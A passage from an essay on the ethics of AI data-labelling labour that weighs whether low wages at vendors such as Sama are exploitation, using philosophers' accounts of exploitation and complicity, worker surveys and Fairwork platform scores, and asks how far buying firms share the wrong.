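Sama's living wage looks like a commitment of that sort. One team calculated the figure, and the company then paid some people less. The senior employee who spoke of the gap said they had personally struggled with it, so at least one person at Sama was sincere. But on Björnsson and Hess's account, a company's commitments are those that govern what it does, and in early 2023 paying a living wage before bonuses was not one of them.

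The raise later that year is harder to judge. Sama accepted the findings, changed its rules and bore the cost, but a company worried about a published score of 0 out of 10 would have done the same as one that felt guilty. So even if Björnsson and Hess are right that companies can be sincere, outsiders can rarely tell when they are.

### When insincere talk binds the speaker

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that sincerity may not matter much. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of "the civilising force of hypocrisy". People who want something for selfish reasons usually have to defend it publicly with a principle that others accept. If they drop the principle as soon as it works against them, they look like opportunists, so they may have to keep honouring it. They may also have to ask for slightly less than they want, because people distrust a principle that matches the speaker's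 interests too neatly.

The management scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen use the term "aspirational talk" for a firm's descriptions of ideals it has not yet reached. They argue that such talk can be empty but can also start change, because employees and outsiders begin to expect what the firm has described. A rule that companies may announce only what they have already achieved would remove that pressure.

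Sama's history supports this reply up to a point. Its managers gave Fairwork access partly because they were involved in international work on fair AI. Its own staff had calculated the living wage that the researchers then compared with the payslips. A vendor that had never promised a living wage would have been much harder to embarrass for failing to pay one. Whether or not the managers cared about the workers, all associates were earning a living wage by the end of 2023.

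Sama had said for years that it paid a living wage, but it fixed the shortfall in pay only after researchers had seen the payslips. A claim can bind a firm only if someone can check it. Sama's other claims were also poorly checked. A 2016 audit, Vota notes, found that only 32 percent of the former workers it sampled had completed the company's follow-up survey, and Sama's claim that 85 percent of former workers went on working or studying relied on a survey of the same design.

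A promise also binds only the firm that makes it. Sama could promise 12-month contracts, but it could not make Meta keep ordering labels. Vota complains that the development organisations backing impact sourcing never allowed for the risk of one client leaving. Elster's mechanism would do more for data workers if it worked on buyers, since they have more money than vendors and are less likely to go bankrupt.

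### Telling useful criticism from self-protection

A company's motives are hard to see, so it is better to judge its criticism by what it commits the company to. One sign is whether the company has given outsiders the means to prove it wrong. In statement 1, the developer accuses its vendor of underpaying the workers. If it publishes the $10 price along with the $2 wage, anyone can ask whether the price was high enough. If it says only that the vendor fell below its standards, nobody can check the accusation, and the developer has protected itself without committing itself to anything.

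What the developer does next matters even more. If it denounces the vendor and moves the work elsewhere at the same price, it loses nothing, while the 500 workers in the back-pay example lose $2 million a year in wages. Staying and making up their whole shortfall would cost it at most $1.5 million a year. As Björnsson and Hess describe it, real indignation fades when the wrongdoer reforms. A developer that offers to stay if the vendor raises wages, and pays its share of the raise, is therefore acting as an indignant critic would, while one that leaves whatever the vendor offers is probably managing a risk. Leaving may still be right if the vendor refuses to change, but then the developer should pay something to the people who lose their jobs.

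Statement 2, in which the developer accuses a rival, is the most likely to be advertising. It becomes useful if the developer publishes the same figures for its own labellers, because the rival will then have a reason to publish better ones. Customers could use the figures to choose between the two firms, and workers could use them to choose between the firms' vendors. A claim to be more responsible than a rival doesn't help customers or workers choose if it includes no wage figures.

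Elster's point about suspiciously convenient principles applies to statement 3, the call for a legal minimum. The developer gives up nothing by asking for a minimum of $2, or for a voluntary code. It gives up little by asking Kenya alone to require $3.50, because it could move the work to another country. It would give up much more by asking its own government to make it answerable for wages at its suppliers abroad. Germany's supply chain law, which took effect in 2023, was a step toward this, requiring companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers. A developer that already pays $3.50 might favour a strict law simply to raise its rivals' costs, but the rivals' workers would still get the raise.

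For statement 4, in which the developer admits paying too little and promises to change, the date of the check matters because almost any firm can keep such a promise while reporters are asking about it. It is better to check the payslips after the developer has renewed the contract or had a bad quarter, when it has more reason to stop paying the extra $1.50.

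## Whether the work is exploitation or a fair bargain

A firm can be complicit in a bargain only if the bargain is unfair. In the hypothetical case, the worker earns $2 an hour where a living wage is $3.50, and every charge against the developer assumes that this gap wrongs her. Defenders of low-paid work reject this assumption. They argue that if her next best job pays $1.70, the vendor has benefited her, and neither the vendor nor its client has done anything wrong.

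The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Some exploitation, such as forced labour, leaves its victims worse off than before, and few people defend it. The disputed cases are those in which both sides gain. Suppose a trader sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert. The sale benefits them both, since she would rather lose the money than her life. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped the modern debate, held that the trader may still be exploiting her, because she should have gained more from the deal. The dispute over data labelling is largely about whether the $2 wage is unfair in the same way.

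### The defence of the bargain

The best defence comes from an older argument about clothing factories. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, argues that a worker's decision to take a sweatshop job matters morally, as a use of her freedom and as evidence of what she prefers. She knows her other options better than a campaigner in another country. If she chose the factory, it was probably the best of them, and a boycott that closes it sends her back to a job she had turned down. Zwolinski also doubts that workers have a moral right to the improvements that campaigners ask companies to make voluntarily. On that view, a developer that pays for $2 labour and later pays for $3.50 labour is being generous rather than correcting a wrong.

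Powell and Zwolinski (2012), in *The ethical and economic case against sweatshop labor*, use economics to set out a list of challenges for critics. One is that raising the price of labour may reduce how much of it firms buy. For example, a developer with a fixed labelling budget of $10 million can buy a million hours at $10 an hour, enough to keep 500 people in full-time work. At $11.50, the price that would cover a living wage, it can buy only about 870,000 hours, and 65 people lose their jobs. The other 435 each earn $3,000 a year more, and total wages rise from $2 million to about $3 million, but the 65 do not benefit. This example assumes that the developer refuses to spend more, as some buyers do.

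Data workers sometimes make the same point. Kirn Gill, who rates search results for Google through the vendor Telus, earned $14 an hour in Missouri in 2025. He expected to lose the job when the state's minimum wage rose from $13.75 to $15, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Sama's layoffs of Kenyan workers after Meta ended its contract are a larger example of what can happen when a buyer leaves.

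There is also good evidence that many people want this work. In Kenya, 67 percent of people aged 15 to 34 are unemployed, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Even Sama's training and jobs raised people's earnings in the randomised trial. Fairwork (2025) describes a Kenyan freelancer, whom it calls Abdi, who bought a laptop with an educational loan and started on Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI. He later moved to Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. The work supported him through university, and he says it taught him to manage clients and his time. He complains at length about Fiverr's 20 percent commission and its 14-day hold on his earnings, but calls the experience rewarding.

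Some workers in the United States have few other options because of illness, disability or childcare. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had caught Covid three times while working on a university campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and then gone back to working online. About a third of the workers in their survey reported a disability, and others fitted the work around small children. Many said they wanted to keep these jobs and have them improved.

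Workers can be happy even with very low pay. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), which presents a collection of news articles for testing language software, hired people on the platform Toloka to compare pairs of articles. It set pay to match Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour. Each accepted pair earned 26 cents, so a worker had to complete one every 14 minutes to reach that wage. Workers rated the project 4.98 out of 5 for its pay, design and organisers. Those who disliked the rate had less reason to stay and leave a rating, but a score that high is hard to dismiss.

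### The non-worseness claim

Wertheimer gave a name to the principle behind much of this defence, the non-worseness claim. Put simply, a deal that benefits both sides cannot be worse than no deal. The full version has four conditions. For one party to deal with another cannot be morally worse than leaving the other alone, provided that:

1. the first party has a right not to deal with the second at all;
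2. both gain from the deal;
3. both consent to it;
4. it imposes no costs on anyone else.

Suppose a storm cuts off a town's electricity and a man drives in with generators, which he sells at twice the usual price. Nobody blames the people in the next town who stayed at home. The seller did more for the victims than they did, so it seems odd to say that he behaved worse. Similarly, few people would condemn an AI developer that had never paid for work in Nairobi, even though it does nothing for people there who need jobs.

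Most philosophers who write about exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the claim that exploiting people is no worse than neglecting them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Exploitation, Social Justice*, a post on a libertarian blog, points out that if the claim is true, the explanation could be that neglect is worse than we thought. That would count against a developer that moved its labelling to a richer country to avoid awkward questions.

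Another reply is that the claim compares hiring nobody with hiring someone at $2, but leaves out the option of hiring her at $3.50. Like the rescuer who saves the parrot and leaves the baby, a vendor that hires at $2 may do better than one that hires nobody and still act wrongly, if it could easily have paid $3.50. This leads to the same odd result, that the vendor is permitted to hire nobody but not to hire her at $2, even though hiring her would be better for her.

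Kates (2023), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, accepts that the relationship between owner and worker is entirely optional, but argues that an owner who enters one must still pay a non-exploitative wage. Many ordinary duties work this way. Nobody has to take a lodger, but a landlord who does must keep the roof from leaking, even if the lodger would otherwise be sleeping in a car.

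Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, argues that the nonworseness claim is misleading as a defence of sweatshops, and Preiss (2015), in *Global Labor Justice and the Limits of Economic Analysis*, questions how much the economics can settle for people who care about more than income. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* takes a middle position that seems the most sensible, holding that low pay can be wrong but that we should sometimes allow it because stopping it would do less good. Wertheimer similarly distinguished how wrong exploitation is from what anyone should do about it.

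On this middle position, a trade union could oppose a boycott of the vendor because 500 workers would lose their wages, and still say that the vendor wrongs them. The defence of sweatshops is much stronger as an argument against boycotts and clumsy bans than as an argument that nobody has done anything wrong.

### How much the worker should get

Calling $2 unfair requires some idea of what would be fair. Karl Marx gave the most famous answer. He held that capitalists force workers who own no factories or machines to sell their labour for less than the value of what they make, and keep the difference. His account relied on the theory that labour is the source of all economic value, which economists have largely abandoned. G. A. Cohen, the philosopher who examined what makes a critic unfit to condemn, argued that Marx did not need this theory, because workers make the things that have value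 and capitalists take part of the value of those things. That description fits a labelled dataset well, but it fits equally well when a lawyer earns $50 an hour for grading a chatbot's answers, so it gives little help in deciding who has the more serious complaint.

Neoclassical economists said that a firm exploits workers when it pays them less than their work adds to its output. It is nearly impossible to calculate how much one labeller's tags add to a model trained on millions of them.

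Wertheimer proposed asking what the parties would agree to in a competitive market where neither lacked information or faced undue pressure. The water seller fails this test because he is the only seller for miles. A vendor in Nairobi might pass it on wages, because so many people want the work that competition could well hold pay near $2. The vendor does worse on information, because workers often don't know who the client is, how long a task will take, or whether their work will be accepted. The test therefore gives a clearer reason to object to the trade's secrecy than to its wages.

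Kuyumcuoğlu reports in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Ruth Sample finds the test too conservative. The test also covers only the terms of the deal, not how well off the two sides are.

Another natural view is that the two sides should share the gains equally. In the invented case, the vendor receives $10 for an hour of work. If its other costs are $5, then $5 remains for wages and profit. At a wage of $2, the worker gains 30 cents over her next best job, which pays $1.70, and the vendor gains $3. An equal split would raise her wage to $3.35, close to a living wage. If the vendor's other costs are $7.50, the two sides have only 80 cents to share, and an equal split would raise her wage to $2.10. The $2 wage therefore splits the gains very unevenly in the first case and almost evenly in the second, and an outsider can't tell which case applies without seeing the vendor's accounts.

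Equal shares give strange results in other cases, though. The hiker in the desert presumably values her life at far more than $1,000. If she values it at $1 million, she gets 99.9 percent of the gains from the sale, and by this measure she is exploiting the man who sold her the water. Equal shares also make a worker's "fair" wage lower when she is worse off to begin with. If the worker's next best job paid $1 instead of $1.70, the equal split in the first case would fall from $3.35 to $3.

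Sample and Jeremy Snyder avoid this problem by starting from what people need. On their view, respect for other people requires us to see their unmet basic needs as a reason to help, whereas an exploiter sees those needs as a chance to make money. Someone who profits from dealing with a person in need without ensuring that her needs are met treats her unfairly. This also explains why the vendor owes the worker something that an unconnected firm does not, since the vendor has chosen to deal with her and is making money from her work.

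The obvious objection to the needs account is that a buyer can't meet all the needs of everyone it deals with. Someone who buys an apple from a poor stallholder does not have to feed her for a year, and two very poor people may trade fairly although neither can meet the other's needs. Paying for labelling by the task raises the same difficulty. Dawn describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in the Colombian city of Medellín who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. It isn't clear which of the five should meet her needs. An hourly living wage solves most of this problem, because each platform then pays its share for the time she works for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that the needs account is fairly easy to apply to wages, even if it is harder to apply to purchases like the apple.

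Need can't fully explain exploitation, since well-off people can also be cheated. But it identifies the cases that matter most and provides a calculable benchmark, though a vendor can meet that benchmark only if the buyer pays enough.

### Why the worker's other options are bad

Zwolinski takes the labeller's other options as given, but some philosophers ask why those options are so bad. Hillel Steiner holds that a $2 wage is exploitative only if the worker would have got more without an earlier injustice. On his view, an employer exploits her if it benefits from someone having unjustly taken away her other chances of work, but not if she earns little because there are many applicants and nobody has treated them unjustly.

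Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that a speaker named Angela compared today's technology companies to the Imperial British East Africa Company, which once ran Kenya. She was speaking at a meeting of Kenya's Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, and told the labellers that they were at "the bottom of the bottom". The comparison has force, but it is hard to use to work out a fair wage, because nobody can say what a labeller in Nairobi would earn today if Britain had never colonised Kenya.

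Zwolinski objects that past injustice doesn't determine whether a bargain is exploitative. If an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the normal price to rebuild it, the builder profits from a wrong without exploiting anyone. A trader who demands a stranded hiker's entire savings exploits her even if she got lost through her own bad planning. Robert Goodin argued more broadly that people should protect the vulnerable whatever made them vulnerable. That seems right for data work, where it would be strange for a labeller's claim to decent pay to depend on why Kenya is short of jobs.

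Other philosophers focus on present rules rather than past wrongs. Gabriel Wollner calls a structure exploitative when it puts someone in a position where she must take unfair advantage of others to earn as much as she can. That describes a vendor that would lose its contract to a cheaper rival if it paid a living wage. Market rules leave workers vulnerable, but particular firms profit from that vulnerability.

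Unfairness alone may be too broad a test for exploitation, since many ordinary sales are slightly unfair to someone. Benjamin Ferguson therefore adds that A exploits B only if A also believes, or ought to believe, that the gains wrong B. A vendor that has the payslips and a calculation of the local living wage will struggle to claim ignorance.

Nicholas Vrousalis instead thinks that exploiters enrich themselves by dominating others, whether or not the split is unfair. Richard Arneson replied that a hungry customer is also in a sandwich seller's power, yet a sale at a normal price wrongs nobody. Power matters more in data work than in a sandwich sale, because a platform can close a worker's account overnight. But this power seems to matter mainly because it lets the platform impose unfair terms.

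### The scores of sixteen platforms

Fairwork gives two points for each of its five subjects, from pay to workers' representation, and a platform can earn the second only after the first. The researchers read the platforms' terms, ask managers for evidence and survey workers. A missing point means that they did not find enough proof, so a low score may partly reflect a platform's refusal to answer questions. In 2025 they scored 16 platforms:

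| Score | Platforms |
|---|---|
| 8 | ComeUp, Elharefa, Translated |
| 7 | Creative Words, Terawork |
| 5 | Prolific |
| 4 | SoyFreelancer |
| 3 | Appen |
| 2 | Fiverr, Remotasks |
| 1 | Clickworker, PeoplePerHour, Upwork |
| 0 | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Freelancer, Microworkers |

The five platforms that scored 7 or 8 sell translation or serve mainly regional markets for freelance work. The platforms best known for data labelling, such as Mechanical Turk, Clickworker, Remotasks and Appen, scored between 0 and 3. Only ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork and Translated earned the point for ensuring that most workers get at least the local minimum wage. Seven of the 16 platforms earned the point for paying on time for all completed work, and none earned the one for bargaining collectively with workers.

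Between February 2024 and January 2025, Fairwork surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. The sample is not representative, and it left out anyone with less than a month on the platform, so it missed people who quit in the first few weeks. Even so, 31.2 percent had at some time not been paid for work they had done, and 38 percent had been paid late. Cloud work was the main source of income for 58 percent, but only 35 percent felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time.

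Alejandra, a pseudonym for a worker in Peru, worked six to nine hours a day for Appen and aimed to earn $10 to $15, or $1.10 to $2.50 an hour. Some days she made only $1 or $3 because too few tasks appeared. In September 2024, the day after she earned $30, the most the platform allowed, she found her account deactivated. Appen's automated reply listed possible offences, none of which she had committed, and four months later she still had no explanation.

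### What Kenyan workers report

Platform pay is hard to compare with a salary, so surveys of workers with regular hours are useful. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* describes a survey of 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025. The researchers sent ten questions through a workers' collective's messaging channel and did not pay respondents. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earned $250 a month working 50 hours a week would have made roughly $1.15 an hour.

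Pidoux and colleagues questioned 81 people through the African Content Moderators Union, which helped to design the survey. Almost all of those who gave a location lived in Kenya, 78 of the 81 were content moderators, and 67 were out of work at the time. Former employees who belong to a union's network, some of them in dispute with their old employers, will probably report more problems than a random sample would. The figures they gave are still fairly specific:

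- Of the 58 who answered the question on pay, 47 reported $500 a month or less, while the national average the researchers used was $590.
- Of the 63 who gave the length of their contracts, 15 had contracts of under three months and seven had no contract.
- Some 44 percent had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61 percent actually worked that long.

These surveys don't refute the claim that the work beats the alternatives. The right comparison is with what the same people would have earned elsewhere. A national average describes people who already have jobs, and many labellers would otherwise have none. The best evidence on what labellers would have earned is still the randomised trial of Sama's training and jobs. It supports Zwolinski's view that workers gain, but it doesn't measure whether they get a fair share, which is the question Sample, Snyder and Wertheimer dispute.

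### Rich countries and experts

Data work in the United States offers a test of whether low pay merely reflects a poor country's labour market. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). They found respondents through social media and workers' networks after a trial run with union members, so people with grievances are probably overrepresented here too. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 22 percent said they had been homeless because they could not afford housing.

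Much of the problem was unpaid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent received pay for that time. Someone on the median wage who waited three unpaid hours a week would effectively earn about $13.60 an hour, just under Missouri's minimum wage at the time. Eight unpaid hours would cut that to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective rate, and 73 percent of them thought it had dropped below the minimum wage for some period.

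Mechanical Turk workers may be paid far less than the wage in the invented case. UCLA Anderson Review mentions an estimate that their median wage is $1.77 an hour.

Expert labelling looks like a much better bargain. Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier has advertised work for biologists, Malay speakers and Spanish-speaking programmers at $30 to $50 an hour, according to Dawn, and the specialists on OpenAI's Stagecraft project earned at least $50. Dawn contrasts this with Remotasks, which Kanyugi of the Data Labelers Association accused of paying about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI says it matches or beats the minimum wage wherever it operates, but Fairwork gave Remotasks neither of its points for pay. Scale AI's claim and Fairwork's score could both be correct if the company bases its rates on a faster pace than people can manage, though nobody outside the company has the data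 to check.

On Sample and Snyder's account, a biologist earning $50 an hour has little to complain about. She might get an unfair share of what her expertise is worth, as a rich man may get too little for his yacht, but few people would be troubled by this. Higher pay doesn't remove every problem. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing if unfinished. One project gave people two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and paid nothing if they failed. A doctoral graduate said the vendor had recruited experts in biology and then given them the same tasks as everyone else.

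Most of the people who helped Tattle, an Indian group, with its data work were satisfied with their pay and cared more about the project's aims than the money, according to *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026). The contributors to one of its projects included academics, journalists, psychologists and fact-checkers, who presumably did not depend on the fee. We can therefore infer little from their satisfaction about labellers who need the work to pay their rent.

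### Harms that no bargain covers

The non-worseness claim protects only deals that meet its four conditions, and some common practices in data work fail them outright.

Unpaid work is the clearest example. A vendor is free not to hire a labeller, but it has no right to withhold pay for work she has done. Unpaid work can also wipe out her benefit from taking the job. In the invented case, she chose a job at $2 an hour over one at $1.70. If she works ten hours and the vendor pays for eight, she earns $1.60 an hour, less than she would have earned in the other job.

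Vendors can avoid paying for work by calling it a test or training. Just over half of the American respondents received nothing for tests they had to pass before getting work, and about a quarter received nothing for training. According to a Kenyan labellers' representative cited by the Pulitzer Center, most workers for the firm Mindrift get no pay for their first month. He says that perhaps ten in a hundred stay, and the firm then asks for another hundred recruits. If that is accurate, the firm gets a month of free work from many of the ninety who leave, and the arrangement is not mutually beneficial.

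Zwolinski's argument also assumes that the worker knows what she has agreed to. She can't weigh her options if the vendor misstates the hours, hides the purpose of the task or suspends people without giving a reason. About 31 percent of the American respondents had been suspended, and most of those lost pay during the suspension. A Brazilian worker on Mechanical Turk told Fairwork that he records himself making gestures at a webcam without knowing whether the videos will be used to train an AI system. He might well have agreed if the client had explained, but his consent to the task doesn't cover whatever the client later does with recordings of his body.

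Disturbing material is a harder case because some workers knowingly choose it. Scale AI says that it warns workers in advance, lets them stop at any time, and provides mental-health resources and an anonymous support line. Most respondents in the American survey could opt out of sensitive content, but 11 percent said their employer would dismiss them if they didn't sign a consent form, and 62 percent said their employer offered no mental health support. One Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and cats being tortured said that refusing might mean having no tasks.

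Pay gives another reason to doubt that workers are bargaining freely over this risk. If they understood it and could easily find other work, employers would have to pay more for the worst material, as they often do for dangerous jobs. The Kenyan survey from December 2025 found no such premium. The 60 of its 134 respondents who saw graphic content every day earned no more than the others, even when the researchers compared people with similar hours and experience. The sample is small and not random, so this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if people take these jobs because they have few others or don't know what the work will do to them.

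Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI company, then worked a second job posing as a sexual chatbot for lonely customers. He told Koebler that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress and lost the ability to be intimate with his wife. No wage he agreed to beforehand could have been a fair price for an injury he did not foresee. An employer that knew the risk could at least have limited his hours and paid for treatment. The association's demands include mental health care, better pay and an end to strict secrecy agreements.

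Asia's wife also suffered, and she never agreed to anything. The fourth condition of the non-worseness claim excludes deals that harm outsiders, and labelling also harms them in ways that are harder to weigh. When one vendor cuts wages to win a contract, it puts pressure on workers at other vendors. Half of the American respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent thought they were training it to replace their own. Critics shouldn't rely too heavily on these job losses, because the family of an injured moderator has a much stronger complaint. Every labour-saving invention replaces someone's work, and few people think every such invention is therefore wrong.

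## How far the company that buys the labour shares in the wrong

A vendor directly wrongs a labeller when it pays her $2 an hour, withholds pay for her test tasks or sends her footage that makes her ill. The company buying her work doesn't pay her itself, and its staff have probably never met her. Whether it shares in the wrong, and how much, depends on what complicity requires, which philosophers answer in quite different ways.

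Donohue (2021) explains in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* that a complicit person bears part of the responsibility for the wrong unless she has an excuse or a justification. She may owe the victims an apology or compensation even though someone else committed the wrong, and her share doesn't in itself reduce the wrongdoer's. So a vendor can't reduce its own guilt by pointing to its client's. But a labeller who is owed $3,000 can collect that sum only once, so someone has to decide how much of it each firm pays.

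### Joining in

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) starts from ordinary cooperation. If two friends plan a picnic and one buys the wine while the other buys the cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", because each acted in order to have one. Kutz thinks people share responsibility for wrongs in much the same way. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* quotes his Complicity Principle, which says that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, even if her part made no difference.

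If Kutz is right, the developer cannot defend itself by saying that the vendor would have paid $2 whoever the client was, or that the developer has no control over the vendor's payroll. The first defence relies on the principle that people answer only for harms they made a difference to, and the second on the principle that they answer only for events they control. Kutz takes both principles seriously, but they conflict with his own, which he applies to what people do together.

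The developer has a better defence. The friends wanted a picnic, whereas the developer wanted accurate labels by Friday and would have been just as pleased if the labellers were rich. Pauer-Studer thinks this kind of reply is a problem for any theory that rests on intentions, because an act fits several descriptions and people who fear blame choose the mildest. The developer describes its act as buying labels, and a critic describes the same act as buying labels made by people paid $2 an hour.

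Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, expands Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough for complicity. On this view, a developer's complicity depends on what it knew about the workers' pay, whatever it hoped for them. Anyone who buys labelling in 2026 can find out that the trade often pays badly. A developer may still honestly not know what its own vendor pays, particularly if the vendor has promised decent wages, as Sama did for years.

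Donohue argues that we are entitled by default to trust other people, without first checking whether our dealings with them make a wrong more likely. A buyer could claim something similar about its vendor, but exceptional circumstances cancel the entitlement, and a suspicious price may well be one. If a living wage is $3.50 an hour and a vendor offers labelling for $4 an hour with everything included, its promises about pay deserve very little trust. At $10, the buyer can't tell from the price whether workers earn a living wage, and asking takes almost no effort.

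Kutz and Lawson would therefore have a buyer find out how a vendor treats its workers before signing, then change the terms or decline. Their principles settle whether a buyer is accountable, but are less help in judging whether a buyer that provides half of a vendor's income is more accountable than one that sends it a single small job.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that the degree of complicity depends on how bad the wrong was, how much the accomplice contributed, how much she knew or should have known, and how willingly she acted. She is more to blame if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They treat people who plan a wrong and carry it out together as joint wrongdoers, which is more than being complicit.

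Graded like this, a buyer's share varies from one harm to another, even within a single contract.

Buyers contribute to low pay through the prices they pay vendors, and large buyers have a lot of influence over those prices. Silva found that the vendor Telus lists "client consolidation" among its business risks and says it may lead clients to push for lower prices. Buyers can also do damage by leaving. After Meta announced its investment in the vendor Scale AI in June 2025, Google left, reportedly to keep its plans away from Meta. Google had provided around $150 million, or 20 percent, of Scale AI's income. A month later, Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI says Meta's investment has no connection to what its contributors earn.

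A buyer contributes far more to the harm from disturbing material, because it chooses the material. OpenAI selected the passages that Sama's workers read in 2021 and knew what was in them, since that was the reason for the contract. OpenAI told TIME that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health provision. That answers a complaint about speed, but it is a weak answer on trauma, because OpenAI could have limited how much of the material each person read or paid for counselling directly.

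The sexual coercion that workers described at Sama's centres is at the other extreme. Clients neither asked for it nor gained from it, and they contributed little more than the business that kept Sama running.

Secrecy mostly affects what a buyer can claim not to know. Amazon recommends labelling vendors to its cloud customers. Silva found that it screens them for cybersecurity and for whether their staff sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no indication that it screens for labour conditions. Amazon says that its supply chain standards, which include safe working conditions, bind all its suppliers. But a firm that checks for non-disclosure agreements could also check what workers' contracts say about wages. Some buyers have closer ties to labelling companies. Google has been an investor in Labelbox, the company behind the labelling platform Alignerr, since 2019, and the investment came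 with a board seat.

An accomplice can also be right to carry on. Lepora and Goodin applied their scheme to aid agencies in the refugee camps around Rwanda after the 1994 genocide, where some of the killers controlled the camps and took a share of the food. Agencies that stayed were helping the killers, but leaving meant abandoning people who needed food. A buyer with a bad vendor faces a milder version of this choice. When Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, Sama tried and failed to persuade it to stay, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Leaving ended Meta's part in whatever Sama did next, but the labellers lost their jobs. If low pay is the problem, a buyer will usually do more good by staying and paying the vendor more, provided the money reaches the workers.

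### What a living wage would cost

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and workers took home between $1.32 and $2, TIME reported in 2023. Sama said that the rate also had to cover premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers. At that rate, the $200,000 contract would buy 16,000 hours of work, so another $1.50 an hour would have added $24,000, or 12 percent, to its cost.

OpenAI bears more responsibility, however, for what the workers had to read than for their low pay, which was probably not the worst feature of that contract. Sama put the Kenyan living wage for 2022 at about $201 a month, or roughly $1.03 an hour for a 45-hour week, so even the lowest-paid labellers on the project earned somewhat more than that. The invented case, where a living wage is $3.50, represents a more expensive place.

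Suppose the developer in the invented case buys 500,000 hours of labelling a year, enough to employ about 250 people full-time. At $10 an hour it pays $5 million, and closing the $1.50 gap would cost another $750,000, or 15 percent more.

Paying the vendor an extra $750,000 doesn't guarantee that the gap closes. The vendor sets wages by what it must offer to hire enough workers, and a higher price from the client doesn't change that. Some 40,000 people had applied for jobs at Sama, so a vendor in its position could keep hiring at the old rate and keep the difference, whether out of greed, to repay investors or to cover a loss on another contract. The workers wouldn't know, since few ever see the client's price.

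A vendor can also raise the rate and pay for fewer hours. American data workers already spend hours waiting unpaid at their screens, and a vendor under pressure could extend that practice. Here is what might become of the money, if the vendor had previously paid for every hour worked:

| What the vendor does | Pay per hour actually worked | Extra money reaching workers in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole increase | $2.00 | $0 |
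| Passes on half | $2.75 | $375,000 |
| Raises the rate to $3.50 but pays for eight hours in every ten | $2.80 | $400,000 |
| Passes on everything | $3.50 | $750,000 |

In two of these cases, the vendor could put "$3.50 an hour" on its website, but in one of them the labeller is still 70 cents short.

A developer that wants the outcome in the last row has to write it into the contract. It can list the wage separately from the vendor's fee, define an hour to include waiting and training, and check payslips against work logs. Telling the labellers what rate the client is paying for would probably help most, because someone who knows she should get $3.50 will notice when she gets $2.75, but secrecy clauses prevent this disclosure.

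Even a raise that reaches the workers can disappear with the contract. Silva describes American raters who worked on Google's AI through the vendor Appen. After they complained and organised with the Alphabet Workers Union, their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended the contract and moved the work to new suppliers, citing efficiency. Silva's account doesn't prove that Google left because of the raise. But a developer that is serious about a living wage needs to demand it from the next vendor as well, or switching vendors will be the cheapest way to comply.

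### Gaining from the wrong

A buyer may owe something to exploited workers even if it did not contribute to their exploitation. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people can acquire duties to victims simply by benefiting from an injustice someone else committed. He reasons that properly condemning an injustice involves wanting its effects undone. A person who calls an act unjust but won't help reverse its effects, because she is enjoying the proceeds, hasn't fully understood what condemning it means.

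Butt's argument is awkward for any firm that deplores low pay across the industry, because it does not depend on proving that the firm drove down a price or knew what a vendor paid. A firm that condemns the wages and keeps the savings they made possible is in the position he describes.

It is hard to find out who gained. In the invented case, the low wage saves $750,000 a year in total. If the vendor's other costs are $7.50 an hour, $1 of the $1.50 gap comes from the low price, so the developer saves $500,000 and the vendor keeps $250,000. If the other costs are only $5 an hour, the vendor keeps all $750,000. On Butt's view, the developer would owe $500,000 in the first case and perhaps nothing in the second, however careless it had been in both.

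The argument also spreads duties very widely, because shareholders and customers gain from cheap labelling too. It seems harsh to make a student pay for the wrong because she uses a free chatbot. Avia Pasternak, in *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014), concentrates on people who willingly take such benefits when they could have avoided them. That description easily fits a developer that took the lowest of several vendors' quotes, but it barely fits the student, who can't see the supply chain and didn't ask for a cheaper one.

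Suppose a buyer pays its vendor enough to cover a $3.50 wage, then finds that the vendor has forged the payslips and kept part of the money. The buyer isn't to blame, because it took care, and it hasn't gained, because it paid the full price. It would be decent to help the workers recover their money, but neither complicity nor benefit obliges the buyer to pay twice.

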